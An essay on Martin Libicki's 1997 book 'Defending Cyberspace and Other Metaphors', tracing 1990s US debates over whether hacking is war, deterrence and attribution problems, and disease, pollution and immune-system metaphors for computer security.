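# Martin Libicki's "Defending Cyberspace and Other Metaphors" (1997)

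## What the book is and why information warfare alarmed Washington by 1996

*Defending Cyberspace and Other Metaphors* is a 110-page book by the American defence analyst Martin C. Libicki about the metaphors that soldiers and officials use for conflict over computers and information. The Center for Advanced Concepts and Technology at the National Defense University (NDU), the Pentagon's university in Washington, published it in February 1997. University Press of the Pacific, which reissued it in 2002, describes it as six essays on whether the popular comparison between cyberspace and a theatre of war has any basis in reality.

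Libicki's title treats "defending cyberspace" as a metaphor. A metaphor presents one thing in terms of another, as when an engineer calls a computer intrusion an attack. It is a form of analogy, a comparison that applies conclusions from a known case to a new one. Someone who calls an intrusion an attack and then asks how the country should retaliate has already assumed, because of the word, that retaliation is called for.

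Libicki was a senior fellow at NDU when the book came out. From 1998 he was a senior policy analyst at RAND, a nonprofit research organisation that has long held Pentagon contracts, where he wrote *Conquest in Cyberspace* (2007). In September 1997, seven months after the book, he wrote about the subject for scientists in *Information Warfare*, an article in the magazine *Physics Today*. The account below of his 1997 views draws on that article and one sentence from page 6 of the book.

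### Seven activities under one name

Information warfare was the 1990s term for efforts to corrupt, deny or exploit an opponent's information while protecting one's own. Two years before the book, Libicki tried to find out what people at the Pentagon meant by the term in a study called *What Is Information Warfare?* (1995). The National Defense University printed it three times in a year.

Libicki begins with a war game he watched in the autumn of 1994, sponsored by the Office of the Secretary of Defense. Red, a middle-income country with a good electronics industry, was preparing to attack a neighbour allied with Blue, the United States. The teams planned their information wars separately. Blue's players proposed using large numbers of hackers to find weak points in Red's computers and fill them with viruses, while Red's players proposed psychological manipulation through the news media.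 The two plans did not overlap, and no one in the room could prove that an operation such as taking down Red's banking system would work, or say what "success" would mean if it did.

Libicki concluded that experts were using the term "information warfare" for seven different activities. He also asked which of them amounted to war, in the ordinary sense of a destructive struggle outside the law over what a state owns or does.

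| Form | What it covers | Was it war? Libicki's answer in 1995 |
|---|---|---|
| Command-and-control warfare | Striking the enemy's commanders and headquarters (the "head") or the links between them and their troops (the "neck") | Yes |
| Intelligence-based warfare | Feeding sensor readings straight to weapons, and hiding from an enemy who does the same | Yes |
| Electronic warfare | Jamming radar and radio; making and breaking codes | Yes |
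| Psychological warfare | Working on the minds of troops, commanders, a public or a whole culture | Yes against troops and commanders; arguable against a public or a culture |
| Hacker warfare | Breaking into civilian computer systems through holes in their security | Potentially |
| Economic information warfare | Cutting a country off from data, or dominating the industries that run on knowledge | Potentially for the blockade; arguable for the dominance |
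| Cyberwarfare | Blackmail with personal files, false data that a computer accepts as true, wars settled by simulation, duels between virtual characters | Potentially for the blackmail and the false data; unlikely for the rest |

In 1995, Libicki used "cyberwarfare", now a common word for hacking between states, as a category for science fiction. He put hacking in a separate category, hacker warfare, which covered only attacks on civilian targets because he counted break-ins to military computers as command-and-control warfare.

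In a shorter paper of the same title, which NDU issued in May 1995, Libicki had asked whether information war was a "unified field or opportunistic assemblage". In the longer study, he firmly concluded that the seven forms were an assemblage. He compared the experts to the blind men who each touch one part of an elephant and call it a tree or a rope, then added that there might be no elephant, only trees and ropes.

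Libicki thought that using "information warfare" loosely caused practical problems. It let people treat one part as the whole, usually the part that some constituency was promoting, which made that part look far more important than it was. His example was Winn Schwartau, an author who used the term almost exclusively for attacks on computer networks. Loose usage also hid whatever the parts might have in common. Thomas Rona, an early proponent, had defined information warfare as competition by information means across the whole range from peace to war and back again, which Libicki thought covered most human activity. Grouping the parts under one heading also made it easy to infer that the United States must dominate "information" as it dominates the air.

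The Joint Chiefs of Staff had already divided information warfare among several of their own offices. The operations directorate was responsible for attacks on enemy command systems, the directorate for communications and computers for protecting American ones, intelligence for battlefield sensors, and long-term planning for the design of future systems.

Libicki divided information warfare into seven forms and concluded that only three could each stand as a separate discipline: command-and-control warfare, intelligence-based warfare and psychological operations. He judged that information blockades and cyberwarfare did not yet exist. Hacker warfare did, but its promoters had "grossly exaggerated" it as an instrument of policy. He classed electronic warfare under whatever purpose it served. His argument does not depend on there being seven forms, since he offered the list only as a way to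 divide a large field into workable parts. He found that in almost every form, the effect of an attack depends heavily on the particular design of the system attacked, much more than the effect of bombing depends on a city's layout.

Libicki was largely dismissive of hacking, and described most of what had happened so far as "a high-tech version of car theft and joy-riding". He imagined hackers shutting down every telephone in the country for a week. The loss would be real, and greater the later the year in which it happened, but he reckoned that it would fall well short of the output lost in a modest recession. He also doubted that the shutdown would drive the public to demand a retreat from a conflict abroad. An attack on the American economy would more likely persuade people that the enemy had to be dealt with harshly. He was more concerned about complacency. Owners could secure their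 important systems at modest cost, he wrote, but might not do so, and a long quiet spell might lull administrators until an organised group struck many critical systems at once.

### The alarm

Others in Washington were coming to a more anxious view, partly through their own war games. In January 1995 the Secretary of Defense set up an executive board on information warfare, and his department asked RAND for a framework for thinking about the problem. Molander, Riddile and Wilson (1996) reported the result in *Strategic Information Warfare*.

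The RAND team adopted an exercise format called "The Day After ...", which earlier researchers had used mainly to study the spread of nuclear weapons. In the scenario, the United States and its allies fought Iran around 2000 over a threat to Saudi Arabia. Senior national security officials played it alongside people from the telecommunications and information systems industries. The team ran the exercise six times between January and June 1995, revising it along the way.

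Molander and colleagues report that the players soon shifted their attention away from the Persian Gulf. There was no front line, and computer attacks might fall on the battlefield, Saudi Arabia's infrastructure, the routes American forces would travel, or the United States. From the six rounds, the team drew seven features of what they called strategic information warfare. Entry was cheap, since an attacker needed expertise and network access but no state sponsor. The lines between crime and war, and between public and private interests, blurred. It became easier to deceive the public. Intelligence agencies did not know whom to watch or which targets were weak. No warning system could distinguish an attack from espionage or an accident. Coalitions exposed each member to the weaknesses of the others. Finally, distance no longer protected the American homeland.

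Some players thought that encryption could make attacks harder to mount, but others answered that it would not stop a corrupt insider or a bomb. None of them wanted the government to take control of the media and the Internet in response to a probable attack.

In *Strategic War ... in Cyberspace*, a short brief on the exercise, Molander, Riddile and Wilson (1996) added that participants took the threat far more seriously the more they learned about it and debated it. They also acknowledged that the problem was hypothetical and that commercial developers might yet build adequate protection into the networks. The participants' growing concern is weak evidence of the danger, because the designers had written the attack into the scenario. Six rounds of play could show how officials would reason in such a crisis and which questions they could not answer, but not whether Iran or anyone else could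 mount the attack. Libicki had noticed the same gap in the 1994 game, where nobody could say which operations would succeed.

The best-known warnings came in July 1996. By Libicki's account, John Deutch, then head of the CIA, told Congress that information warfare was the second most serious threat to national security, just below weapons of mass destruction in terrorist hands. On the same day, Libicki writes, Deputy Attorney General Jamie Gorelick ranked it first and called for the equivalent of a Manhattan Project to restore the country's security. A presidential commission on the nation's vulnerability was created that month.

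Libicki granted that the fears had some basis. Intruders were getting into computers on the Internet about a million times a year, and hackers had reportedly moved $10 million out of Citibank accounts. About 95% of the US military's unclassified communications ran over the public telephone network. He thought hacking attracted particular attention because computers were spreading everywhere, much of their output was passed on without a human looking at it, and an attacker didn't need a large budget or a large force.

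These facts had given rise to what Libicki called an entirely new theory of information warfare, in which the enemy bypasses the armed forces. Intruders enter the information infrastructure, the mostly private telephone, computer and control networks on which a society depends. They rewrite files and leave hidden ways back in. Telephones and power then fail, trains and aircraft go astray, medical devices malfunction and bank records become garbled. The shock leaves the country psychologically unable to resist whatever the attackers do next. The attackers may have done all this from another continent without leaving physical evidence.

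The theory combines several claims, each of which needs its own evidence. Frequent break-ins, including the theft from Citibank, show that many computers were badly protected, but not that anyone could disable many different systems together and keep them disabled. They are even weaker evidence that a population would lose the will to resist.

### What a metaphor settles in advance

The Manhattan Project was a secret wartime programme in which the government was both funder and customer, and it ended with a finished weapon. Gorelick's analogy suggests that computer security is a job for the state, that a concentrated effort can complete it, and that it mainly lacks money and scientists. Each of these may be true, but the comparison does not establish any of them. Most of the computers in question belonged to private companies, which bought new equipment and software every year.

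The comparison used to describe an attack often affects who is held responsible for it. In 1995, Libicki illustrated this with a refinery explosion that damages the neighbourhood. If a foreign missile caused it, nobody blames the refiner, because the country keeps armed forces to deal with missiles. If a gunman caused it, the police bear part of the burden, though the neighbours may fairly ask whether the refiner had a fence and guards. If a hacker caused the same explosion by opening a valve from the Internet, Libicki held the refiner responsible, because the company ought to know everything about its own control system, while the government may know nothing about it. An official who calls the hacker's work an attack on the United States treats it like the missile and shifts the cost from the refiner to the taxpayer.

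The choice of comparison also affects what people count as success. Air superiority means being able to fly while keeping the enemy's aircraft from flying, so anyone who thinks of information in that way will aim for "information dominance". Libicki thought lorries were a better comparison. An army may have much better supply lines than its enemy, but its lorries do not keep the enemy's lorries off the road. He likewise expected both sides' messages to get through in most conflicts. On that view, the sensible aim is to keep one's own systems working.

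Tank crews believe the best weapon against a tank is another tank, and submariners believe the same of submarines. Libicki observed that only a few hackers argued that the best defence against hacking was more hacking. He worried that a separate corps of information warriors would think like tank crews and look for enemy counterparts to fight, when its useful work was to supply and protect information for everyone else. Molander and colleagues describe the RAND exercise in terms such as "theatres of operation" and "tactical warning", which also point towards a military response.

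Metaphor is still unavoidable, and it isn't always harmful. A Hurst Publishers post on analogies in cyber security notes that a metaphor can make a problem easier to understand and draw attention to connections people might otherwise miss. Libicki's objection, on page 6 of the book, was that "to use metaphor in place of analysis verges on intellectual abuse" (quoted in Betz and Stevens, *Analogical Reasoning and Cyber Security*, 2013).

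Libicki often used comparisons himself, and his treatment of one in 1995 suggests how he thought they should be judged. Some people asked whether the United States should give up offensive hacking in the hope that others would do the same, as with nuclear arms. Libicki rejected the comparison because that hope depends on each superpower being able to watch the other's stockpile and adjust its own, whereas hackers prepare in secret. A rival that cannot see what the United States has built, or has declined to build, has much less to react to.

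## Libicki's case in 1997 against treating hacking as war

Two years after rejecting the comparison between hacking and nuclear arms, Libicki examined the word "warfare" in a similar way in *Physics Today*. He asked what people who use the word assume about the intruder, the means of defence and the defender, and found that most hacking did not fit those assumptions.

### What the word takes for granted

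Libicki wrote that calling something warfare presupposes motive and organisation. An army has a purpose and a chain of command, so its opponent can ask what it wants, watch it prepare and threaten things it values. The best-known intrusion of the period gave defenders little chance to do any of this. In March 1994 hackers entered the network of Rome Laboratory, an Air Force research centre in New York State. According to *War in Cyberspace* (Air & Space Forces Magazine, 1998), the laboratory took five days to notice. The intruders took complete control of 30 systems and used the laboratory to enter about 100 others, some of them at NASA. They were Richard Pryce, a 16-year-old in London with a modest home computer, and Matthew Bevan, a computer technician from Cardiff a few years older, though their targets might have suggested a foreign intelligence service.

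Libicki also complained that advocates of information warfare had "exhumed the vocabulary of the cold war". They spoke of deterrence and of indications and warning, the military practice of watching for signs that an enemy is preparing to attack. They wanted graded alert levels for computer attacks, modelled on the armed forces' defence readiness conditions (DEFCONs). They also wanted a "minimum essential information infrastructure", a core of networks that would keep working in a crisis, and plans for rebuilding the rest.

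Warning and alert levels made sense when an attack required missiles and bombers that the other side could see, but they are much harder to apply to networks. In June 1991, one mistyped character in switching software cut off 6.7 million telephone lines in the Washington area for several hours. An attack might have looked much the same, so an alert system that reacted to telephone failures would have raised a false alarm. The objection has less force against the plans for rebuilding, since a telephone company needs a way to restore service after either sabotage or a programming error.

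### The national firewall and forced entry

Libicki argued that the United States could not build a national firewall, a filter controlling what traffic enters the country's networks. Nor could it force others to build firewalls, regulate the security features of private systems, or inspect their source code, the text programmers write to create software. He was answering the idea that if hacking is war, defending against it seems like a job for a government agency.

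A national firewall was less practical than it seemed. Phillip Lacombe, staff director of the presidential commission on infrastructure, pointed out that an online attack from abroad had to arrive through one of just over a dozen major satellite stations or through a telecommunications cable. But he added that an attacker could send three harmless pieces of data that became malicious only when combined. An attacker using a computer inside the United States would avoid the border altogether. Libicki was still making the argument years later, saying in an interview with The CyberWire that firewalls miss previously unseen attacks and do little about tampered hardware, disloyal insiders or intruders already inside.

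Libicki's claim about regulation concerned American law and politics in the 1990s rather than the nature of computers. Recent experience supported it. In 1994 the government tried to persuade companies to adopt Clipper, an encryption system that officials could unlock with legal authority, and industry refused. Bruce Berkowitz (2001), in *Information Warfare: Time to Prepare*, cites this as evidence of how much influence Washington had lost. Berkowitz still thought the government could change companies' behaviour through subsidies and through laws making them liable for careless security.

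Libicki's most quoted reason for leaving defence to owners was that "in cyberspace, there is no such thing as forced entry". Unlike a bomber, who can destroy a building whatever its owner has done, an intruder needs a path into the computer that the owner created or, more often, one already in the software that the owner failed to close.

A demonstration in 1997 illustrates Libicki's point. *Fortune* magazine arranged for WheelGroup, a security firm founded mostly by former Air Force information warfare staff, to break into a large New York company with the company's consent. WheelGroup went around the company's good, expensive firewall. Starting from the telephone number on an employee's business card, the team used a program from the Internet to dial 1,500 similar numbers and find which ones a computer answered. A fax server prompted them to log in. Another machine displayed a bare command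 prompt, and typing "Win" brought up Windows and then the tax department's records. The company could have prevented this by finding its own modems and locking or removing them, but the armed forces could have done nothing to prevent it.

The rule does not cover every kind of attack. In the winter of 1996–97, some 30,000 messages flooded the e-mail system at Langley Air Force Base in Virginia and nearly shut it down for several hours. The senders did not have to break in, because mail systems accept messages from strangers. Libicki knew that networks were easy to flood, and he suggested that charging for traffic would help. The rule also puts too much of the burden on owners when a commercial product is flawed. A bank that buys an operating system usually cannot inspect the source code any more than the government can, so the software's maker bears some of the responsibility.

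### Deterrence without a known attacker

Libicki's article lists deterrence among the ideas borrowed from the Cold War but does not examine it in detail. A workshop at the National Defense University had already done so, and Gary Wheatley and Richard Hayes wrote up its discussions in *Information Warfare and Deterrence* (1996). A threat of punishment works only if the defender can identify the attacker, both sides know roughly what will provoke a response, and the penalty is believable and proportionate to the harm.

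The workshop's participants thought that attackers would try to stay anonymous or disguise an attack as a system error or design flaw. They cited Department of Defense tests in which staff detected about 5% of attacks and reported 5% of those, or 25 out of every 10,000 attacks. The participants took this 0.25% as the likelihood of knowing about an attack, but it is the likelihood that a report reaches the authorities, and the chance of catching anyone was even lower.

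The Rome Laboratory case shows how attribution could go wrong even when the victim was watching closely. Pryce routed his connections through South America, Europe, Mexico and Hawaii. On 14 April 1994 Bevan copied data from a NASA centre to a computer in Latvia, which was only an intermediate stop. According to George Smith's *An Electronic Pearl Harbor?* (1998), the investigators assumed the worst, that someone in eastern Europe was after sensitive information. A day later the hackers used the laboratory's computers to download files from the Korean Atomic Research Institute, which was in South Korea. The Air Force feared that it was in North Korea, which might have treated the intrusion as an American act of war. The investigators got their lead from an informant who had talked to Pryce online. The British police arrested Pryce in May 1994 and Bevan two years later.

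Anonymity is less useful to a government that wants concessions, since it has to say who is making the demand. Attackers are hardest to identify when they spy or commit sabotage without making a demand.

Seventy percent of the participants voted for a declared American policy on what should provoke a response, 17% voted against and 13% were ambivalent. They recommended promising "an appropriate response" to attacks on the United States "by whatever means", without specifying how much damage would count. Some of the doubters thought that nobody yet understood such attacks well enough to set a policy, and some thought that ambiguity would deter attackers. Any threshold would have been a problem. Break-ins were so common that a low one would commit the country to constant retaliation, but if it were high, attackers would know how much they could do without risking retaliation.

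A British court fined Pryce £1,200, and a Swedish hacker who jammed Miami's emergency telephone lines paid the equivalent of $345. Fines this small would hardly deter a determined intruder, and a military response to a teenager would be absurd. Retaliating in kind against a state would also be difficult. Libicki noted, when discussing offensive operations, that little physical evidence shows whether an attack has corrupted the other side's data, so a government could not easily tell whether its reply had done too much, too little or nothing.

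Despite these problems, the participants concluded that existing American policy already deterred many attacks, because the United States stood ready to answer any attack on its interests with its police or armed forces. They also assumed that visible defences would discourage attackers who expected to fail, although some hackers would enjoy the challenge. Discouraging attackers this way does not require a government to identify a culprit, set a threshold or choose a penalty, and it fits well with Libicki's advice to secure important systems. The problems mainly weaken threats of punishment, the subject of a book he published in 2009.

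### Why a crippling attack is harder than it looks

A hostile state would have the motive and organisation that Pryce lacked. Libicki did not rule out a computer version of Pearl Harbor, in which an enemy disabled American military command long enough to act freely elsewhere. But he thought keeping the system down would be far harder than taking it down. The most sensitive military systems rarely connected to outside networks, and encryption and internal partitions limited what an intruder could reach. He gave three reasons for doubt about an attack on civilian society.

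One of Libicki's arguments was that nothing close to a very large computer attack on the United States had happened. The country had depended on computers since the 1960s and had more than one enemy, so he found it odd that none had tried. He also argued that if there were many small incidents and at least one very large one, there should be medium-sized ones too.

Suppose, for illustration, that incidents costing at least ten times as much are a tenth as common. For every incident costing at least $1 billion, there would then be about ten costing at least $100 million, 100 costing at least $10 million and 1,000 costing at least $1 million. A country that has suffered thousands of minor break-ins but none costing $100 million or more therefore has some reason to think that a billion-dollar attack is unlikely.

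How strongly an absence of $100 million incidents counts against a billion-dollar one depends on the assumptions. If incidents occur independently and a decade passes without one costing at least $100 million, we can be 95% confident that the true average is no more than about three per decade. If the number of incidents falls in proportion to cost, there could still be up to 0.3 billion-dollar incidents per decade, which is roughly a one-in-four chance of at least one. If the number falls more slowly, with the square root of cost, we would expect only about three incidents of at least $100 million for each billion-dollar one, so their absence is weaker evidence. Libicki's claim that intermediate incidents have to exist is too strong.

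A more serious objection is that the thefts and teenage break-ins on record may not show what a state could do. Berkowitz argued that a military hacking team, unlike a prankster, would spend weeks or months secretly mapping its targets and would not reveal itself until it had to. If so, a state's first large attack could come without any intermediate ones before it. Libicki partly conceded this when he wrote that, just before Pearl Harbor, one could have asked why nothing had happened.

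His second reason applies to states too. The information infrastructure had many owners and designs. Some systems had backups or could revert to manual control, while others would fail completely if one part failed. An attacker who planted faults in advance risked discovery, while one who planted them at the last moment would rely on many untested faults working together. If the attacker built up the damage gradually, administrators would notice and tighten security before it peaked. If the failures were slow and scattered, they would look like ordinary breakdowns and put no pressure on anyone.

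Berkowitz answered that attackers could prepare. An intelligence service could steal passwords, place agents inside the target and help insert hidden flaws at software companies, while hackers built a copy of the network's design to find its weak points. This would reduce the uncertainty about any one target, but disabling many systems at once would still be difficult. Smith saw another problem for the attacker, since altering a database without arousing suspicion takes inside knowledge. An agent who can supply that knowledge can also disrupt the system in person, perhaps by smashing the server with a hammer.

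Libicki's third reason was that security in 1997 was so poor that owners still had many inexpensive improvements to make. People chose easily guessed passwords, and operating systems let users alter files they should never have seen, yet the country had coped. A nuclear plant could disconnect its controls from outside networks. A bank could accept only a few types of message, as a cash machine does, because it is hard to enter a virus through a keypad. Administrators could keep logs on media that an intruder could not erase.

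Libicki compared forecasts of disaster to applying the airline accident rates of the 1950s to the passenger numbers of the 1990s. Boeing had made its aircraft safer because frightened people did not fly, and he expected businesses to stay off the Internet until they trusted it. This is the weakest of the three arguments because it shows that owners could improve security, but not that they would do so in time. Libicki himself had worried in 1995 that they would not.

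### The commission, Berkowitz and Smith

A month after Libicki's article, the President's Commission on Critical Infrastructure Protection reached a more worried conclusion in *Critical Foundations* (1997). The commission, chaired by retired Air Force general Robert Marsh, spent 15 months studying eight sectors, including electricity, banking, transport and water. It found no evidence of an impending computer attack that could cripple them, but warned against complacency because the means of exploiting their weaknesses were widespread. Most activity so far came from vandals, recreational hackers and lone thieves. Organised crime and industrial spies posed a greater threat, and the commission's ultimate concern was attack by foreign governments or terrorists.

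The commission's remedies were closer to Libicki's than the alarm of 1996 might have suggested. It wanted private owners to protect themselves against common hacking tools, which would also give them some protection against terrorists using the same tools. The government would collect information about attackers and share it with the owners. The commission proposed a small White House office to coordinate the work and an increase in federal spending from $250 million to $500 million a year, far short of a Manhattan Project. It also concluded that officials would at first have to treat every computer attack as a crime, and bring in other agencies if they found a foreign government behind it or if the attack was large enough to require them. Under that procedure, officials would not assume an attacker's motive or organisation before investigating.

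The commission left open whether a computer attack could be an act of war. A military exercise called Eligible Receiver had shown why that mattered. The simulated attack fell outside every combat commander's mission, so the Joint Staff took charge, which it could not legally do in a real conflict.

Berkowitz thought the reliance on law enforcement had gone too far. In 1998 the government placed its new centre for monitoring attacks in the FBI, which investigates crimes after they happen. He wanted companies to have direct links to military commanders, joint exercises, and officers working inside the civilian centres that collect reports of intrusions. He agreed with Libicki that the government could not find and fix the flaws in private systems.

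Libicki also thought that arguing over an electronic Pearl Harbor missed the point. An enemy might attack a commercial port's computers to delay ammunition on its way to the Persian Gulf or the Taiwan Strait. Such an attack would not need to paralyse the country, so his doubts about a nationwide collapse do little to address this threat. It would also have a military purpose and an organisation behind it, and calling it warfare would be accurate.

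Smith disputed the evidence behind the alarm. Officials and journalists often repeated that hackers had broken into Pentagon computers 250,000 times in 1995. He traced the number to the Defense Information Systems Agency, which had received about 500 reports, assumed that victims reported only 0.2% of intrusions, and multiplied by 500. If it had assumed 2%, its estimate would have been 25,000. Kevin Ziese, who led the Rome Laboratory investigation, called the figure bogus and said it included users' mistakes and harmless probes.

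Smith also noted that a main author of a 1997 Pentagon advisory report, which recommended spending $580 million on security research, was an executive at a company that sold computer security. This financial interest was a good reason to ask for evidence, though it did not make the report's warning false. Deputy Defense Secretary John Hamre said that the 30 to 35 people playing the attackers in the Eligible Receiver exercise had proved they knew how to take down the country's power system, but the Pentagon would not release enough detail for outsiders to check. Smith was unimpressed by the part of the exercise he could examine, in which the planners had assumed that an e-mail saying the 911 emergency line had failed would make everyone who read it dial 911 and overload the system.

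Smith accepted that there might be a real problem, and his evidence does not show that a state lacked the ability to attack. He advised the Pentagon to stop trying to develop offensive hacking and put the effort into basic security. He wrote that organisations that did not intend to take security seriously should not connect their computers to the Internet.

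## Disease, pollution and the immune system as alternatives

Libicki wanted a comparison that presented basic security as the routine work it is. Near the end of his *Physics Today* article, he suggested that hacking might be "more akin to disease and pollution" than to war. Germs and dirt are always present in the environment, and a system has to filter them out. He also compared computer security to safety engineering, the work of keeping complicated machines from failing dangerously, and gave the example of protecting airliners from geese.

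### What the comparisons cover

Libicki thought the disease and pollution metaphors had an advantage because they put "rogues and idiots together". The defender can act without first establishing a motive, which had taken investigators a long time in the Rome Laboratory case. If an absurd command can make a control system open the wrong valve, the system needs fixing whether the command came from a saboteur or a tired operator. Engineers likewise design jet engines to survive bird strikes without considering intent.

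The comparisons also cover every unwanted flow through a network, including false or self-serving information and unsolicited messages. "Pollution" describes the flood of e-mail at Langley better than "intrusion" does. Libicki wrote that thinking this way would, at the very least, return responsibility to the people who design and run the systems.

One of Libicki's scenarios shows why he wanted a word other than "attack". A hacker places a virus in thousands of computers and later triggers it in one or two of them, perhaps with a key word in an innocent-looking text. Each infected computer sets off others, and thousands of sites are flooding the network before their owners know. The owners are victims, but their machines are also the source of the flood, so they resemble a factory owner whose leaking tank accidentally harms the neighbours. It would be absurd to treat the owners of the computers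 as combatants, but reasonable to ask whether they should pay for the damage.

Governments limit pollution and run public health services, so a reader could take Libicki's comparisons to disease and pollution as an argument for inspectors and compulsory standards. Libicki thought the United States could not impose these on private systems.

Safety engineering has a different weakness, which is that a saboteur can cause several failures at once. Libicki says Boeing's method was to ensure that no single failure on an aircraft would be fatal by itself. This works well when failures are unrelated. If, for example, a main control and its backup each failed independently once in 1,000 flights, both would fail on the same flight about once in a million flights. But that figure doesn't apply when a saboteur studies both and disables them together.

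### Alberts on disease, drugs and crime

David Alberts, who ran NDU's directorate for advanced concepts, made a similar comparison when he briefed officials from several agencies at the request of the Deputy Secretary of Defense. The briefing, *Defensive Information War*, likened defence against computer attacks to society's efforts against disease, drugs and crime. According to *Information Warfare and Deterrence*, participants in the NDU deterrence workshop received the briefing as advance reading.

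Most of the similarities Alberts listed concern money and politics. Public and private organisations would have to work together, and the people responsible would never think they had enough funding. Short bursts of frenzied activity would be followed by long periods of apathy, when leaders would struggle to keep programmes going. Solutions would be compromises, for instance between the police and defenders of civil liberties. People would also adjust their behaviour and accept some losses as a normal part of doing business. Alberts expected to keep the risk at an acceptable level, not to eradicate attacks.

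Alberts also wrote that drug cartels and criminals learn from their mistakes and that even viruses "learn". A virus changes through mutation and selection, without a plan, whereas a cartel can find out what the police are doing and work around it. Because Alberts included drugs and crime, his comparison covers organised opponents, unlike Libicki's comparisons with germs and geese.

Alberts kept the language of war for the most serious cases. He divided threats into everyday, potentially strategic and strategic, and gave private organisations the main responsibility for everyday threats and government for strategic ones. He cited an estimate that more than 90% of attacks used existing tools and techniques, so he expected basic defences to stop most attacks. Intelligence agencies could then watch a smaller number of skilled opponents. He called a planned, coordinated assault "Digital War" and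 counted deterrence and warning among the main challenges.

This division is more sensible than applying one comparison to everything, but it is hard to use during an attack. Alberts acknowledged that an attack on infrastructure could belong to any of the three classes, depending on its nature and circumstances. He also wanted minimum levels of defence for different kinds of data and clearer legal liability, so for him a comparison with disease was compatible with substantial regulation.

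### How much protection stops an epidemic

Public health researchers can calculate how much protection is enough to stop an outbreak. The following example is not Libicki's. Suppose that each infected computer would infect four others before its owner cleaned it if no computers were protected. If a share *p* of all computers is protected, and the infection reaches computers at random, each infected one will infect only 4 × (1 − *p*) others. The outbreak dies out when that number is below one, which requires *p* to be greater than 1 − 1/4, or 75%.

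With half the computers protected, each infected machine infects two more, and the tenth round alone adds 1,024. With 80% protected, each infects 0.8 on average, and an outbreak that starts with one computer ends after reaching about five. The remaining 20% are still vulnerable, but an infection is less likely to reach them because the other computers are protected.

This reasoning suits a worm, a program that spreads by itself through a flaw in other software. Calder, in *Worms and Trojans*, reports that the number of computers infected by the Code Red worm in July 2001 doubled every 37 minutes and eventually reached about 359,000. The Slammer worm of January 2003 doubled every 8.5 seconds and infected more than 90% of vulnerable machines within ten minutes. At those rates, one infected computer becomes about 1,000 in six hours with Code Red and in less than a minute and a half with Slammer.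 Administrators might have time to install some protection while Code Red was spreading, but they would need to install it before Slammer appeared.

An intruder who has chosen a target can break in without an epidemic, so protecting computers elsewhere in the country does not help the target. If a company has 100 computers, each with a 99% chance of being properly protected, it is far above the 75% threshold. Yet if the chances are independent, there is a 63% probability that at least one computer is not properly protected. The intruder can try them all, as WheelGroup did in its search for modems.

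In 2010, Rattray and colleagues proposed a model of "cyber public health" for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. As Betz and Stevens describe it, the proposal treats malicious activity as a disease with methods of transmission and a period of infectiousness. The remedies are universal sanitisation, inoculation, and quarantine and isolation. Inoculation could mean correcting a flaw before a worm exploits it, and quarantine could mean disconnecting an infected machine. Quarantine would therefore require someone with the authority to disconnect machines, possibly against their owners' wishes.

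Writers who used medical vocabulary also treated the subject as a matter of national security. Rattray and colleagues wanted a healthier network to secure American and international interests. Betz and Stevens point out that people have long talked about infectious disease in terms of war, as something to "fight".

Other writers objected that computer viruses have authors. Betz and Stevens quote Helmreich (2000), who wrote that people create viruses to invade other people's programs without their knowledge. He traced the origins of viruses to relations between political and economic systems and those who want to criticise or disrupt them. Comparing viruses to germs can hide these origins. Libicki saw an advantage in treating rogues and idiots alike, but from this point of view it is the main fault. Both positions are reasonable, because an administrator can close a security hole without considering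 who wrote the virus, while a police officer or a diplomat has to consider the author.

Biological mechanisms do not carry over well either. Li and Knickerbocker (2007), also quoted by Betz and Stevens, thought close comparisons of how infection physically works were "bound to fail". Kraus, who compared viruses with self-reproducing programs in 1980, noted that a biological virus actively intrudes into a cell, while a program can do nothing until the operating system runs it. This distinction supports Libicki's claim that there is no forced entry in cyberspace, but it counts against the disease comparison Libicki offered in the same article, since germs do force their way in.

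This objection does not affect the calculation above, which depends on the rate of spread and not on how infection happens. Helmreich's objection is a bigger problem for the calculation, because a worm's author can study the protection and release a version that defeats it. The protected share may then fall from 75% to almost nothing at once.

### Building an immune system

In the body, skin keeps out most germs and specialised cells look for those that get in, so each cell does not have to defend itself alone. Computer scientists were copying parts of this arrangement before Libicki's book appeared. Schrom, Kinzig and colleagues give a short history in *Challenges in cybersecurity*. Early intrusion detection systems compared activity on a computer with a database of known attacks, so they were of little use against new ones. In 1996 Stephanie Forrest and colleagues created a system that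 learned normal behaviour by observing it and responded to unfamiliar patterns.

Much unfamiliar activity is harmless. Suppose a network handles a million events a day, ten of them malicious, and a detector wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones. Its operators will get about 10,000 false alarms a day and at most ten real ones. The body has a similar problem because immune cells can attack healthy tissue. As one safeguard, T cells, a type of white blood cell, need a second signal before they act. In 2000 Somayaji and Forrest imitated this safeguard in a system called process Homeostasis to reduce damaging false alarms.

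The same year, Hofmeyr and Forrest applied more of these ideas to whole networks. Their system discarded any detector that reacted to normal activity, a process called negative selection, and responded faster to attacks it had encountered before. They also varied how patterns were presented to the detectors, so that one blind spot would not leave the whole network vulnerable.

Schrom and colleagues call these systems success stories but add that they are decades old. Forrest is a co-author, so the favourable judgement comes partly from an inventor of the systems. The paper's caution about the comparison is more useful. Natural selection favours immune systems that help the host reproduce, which may explain why the body tolerates some parasites as chronic infections. A company cannot tolerate spies in the same way, because they can copy its designs without disrupting its computers.

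Computer attackers also have a wider range of aims than parasites do. Schrom and colleagues compare spyware to cytomegalovirus, a herpesvirus that hides in the body for long periods, and contrast it with Ebola, which spreads by destroying its host quickly. A defence against one may be useless against the other. In both fields, the response can also do harm. Inflammatory signals from many sites of infection can send a patient into septic shock, and shutting down an infected computer can disrupt traffic across a wider network.

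Libicki probably returned to the immune system in 2015. That June, Columbia University's School of International and Public Affairs (SIPA) held a workshop on cyber security with Stanford University. SIPA's *2015 Multidisciplinary Workshop on Cyber Security* (2015) lists his paper *A Global Immune System*, and SIPA's agenda places him in the session on deterrence. The paper is probably SIPA's unsigned, undated outline *An Immune System for Cyberspace as Deterrence*, though the titles differ.

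The outline presents the usual forms of deterrence as unsatisfactory. Punishment is risky, and if defences are good enough to deter attackers, it is unclear why anyone needs deterrence as well. The outline instead proposes threatening attackers with the loss of their tools. Sensors across many networks would look for signs of skilled, persistent intruders, and the system would share the characteristics of their tools worldwide. These tools include everything from malicious code and network addresses to tricks for deceiving people.

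For example, a tool that costs $1 million to develop and works against 100 victims costs $10,000 per victim. If the sensors expose it after five, it costs $200,000 per victim. That could ruin a criminal business based on many small thefts, but it would not stop a government that thought a single secret was worth $5 million. Like the epidemic calculation, the scheme works best against attackers who need many victims.

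The scheme still has two attractions. Defenders do not have to know who the attacker is, so attribution matters much less, and the scheme takes account of the attacker's choices. On the second point Libicki goes beyond biology without saying so, because making infection harder does not deter a germ.

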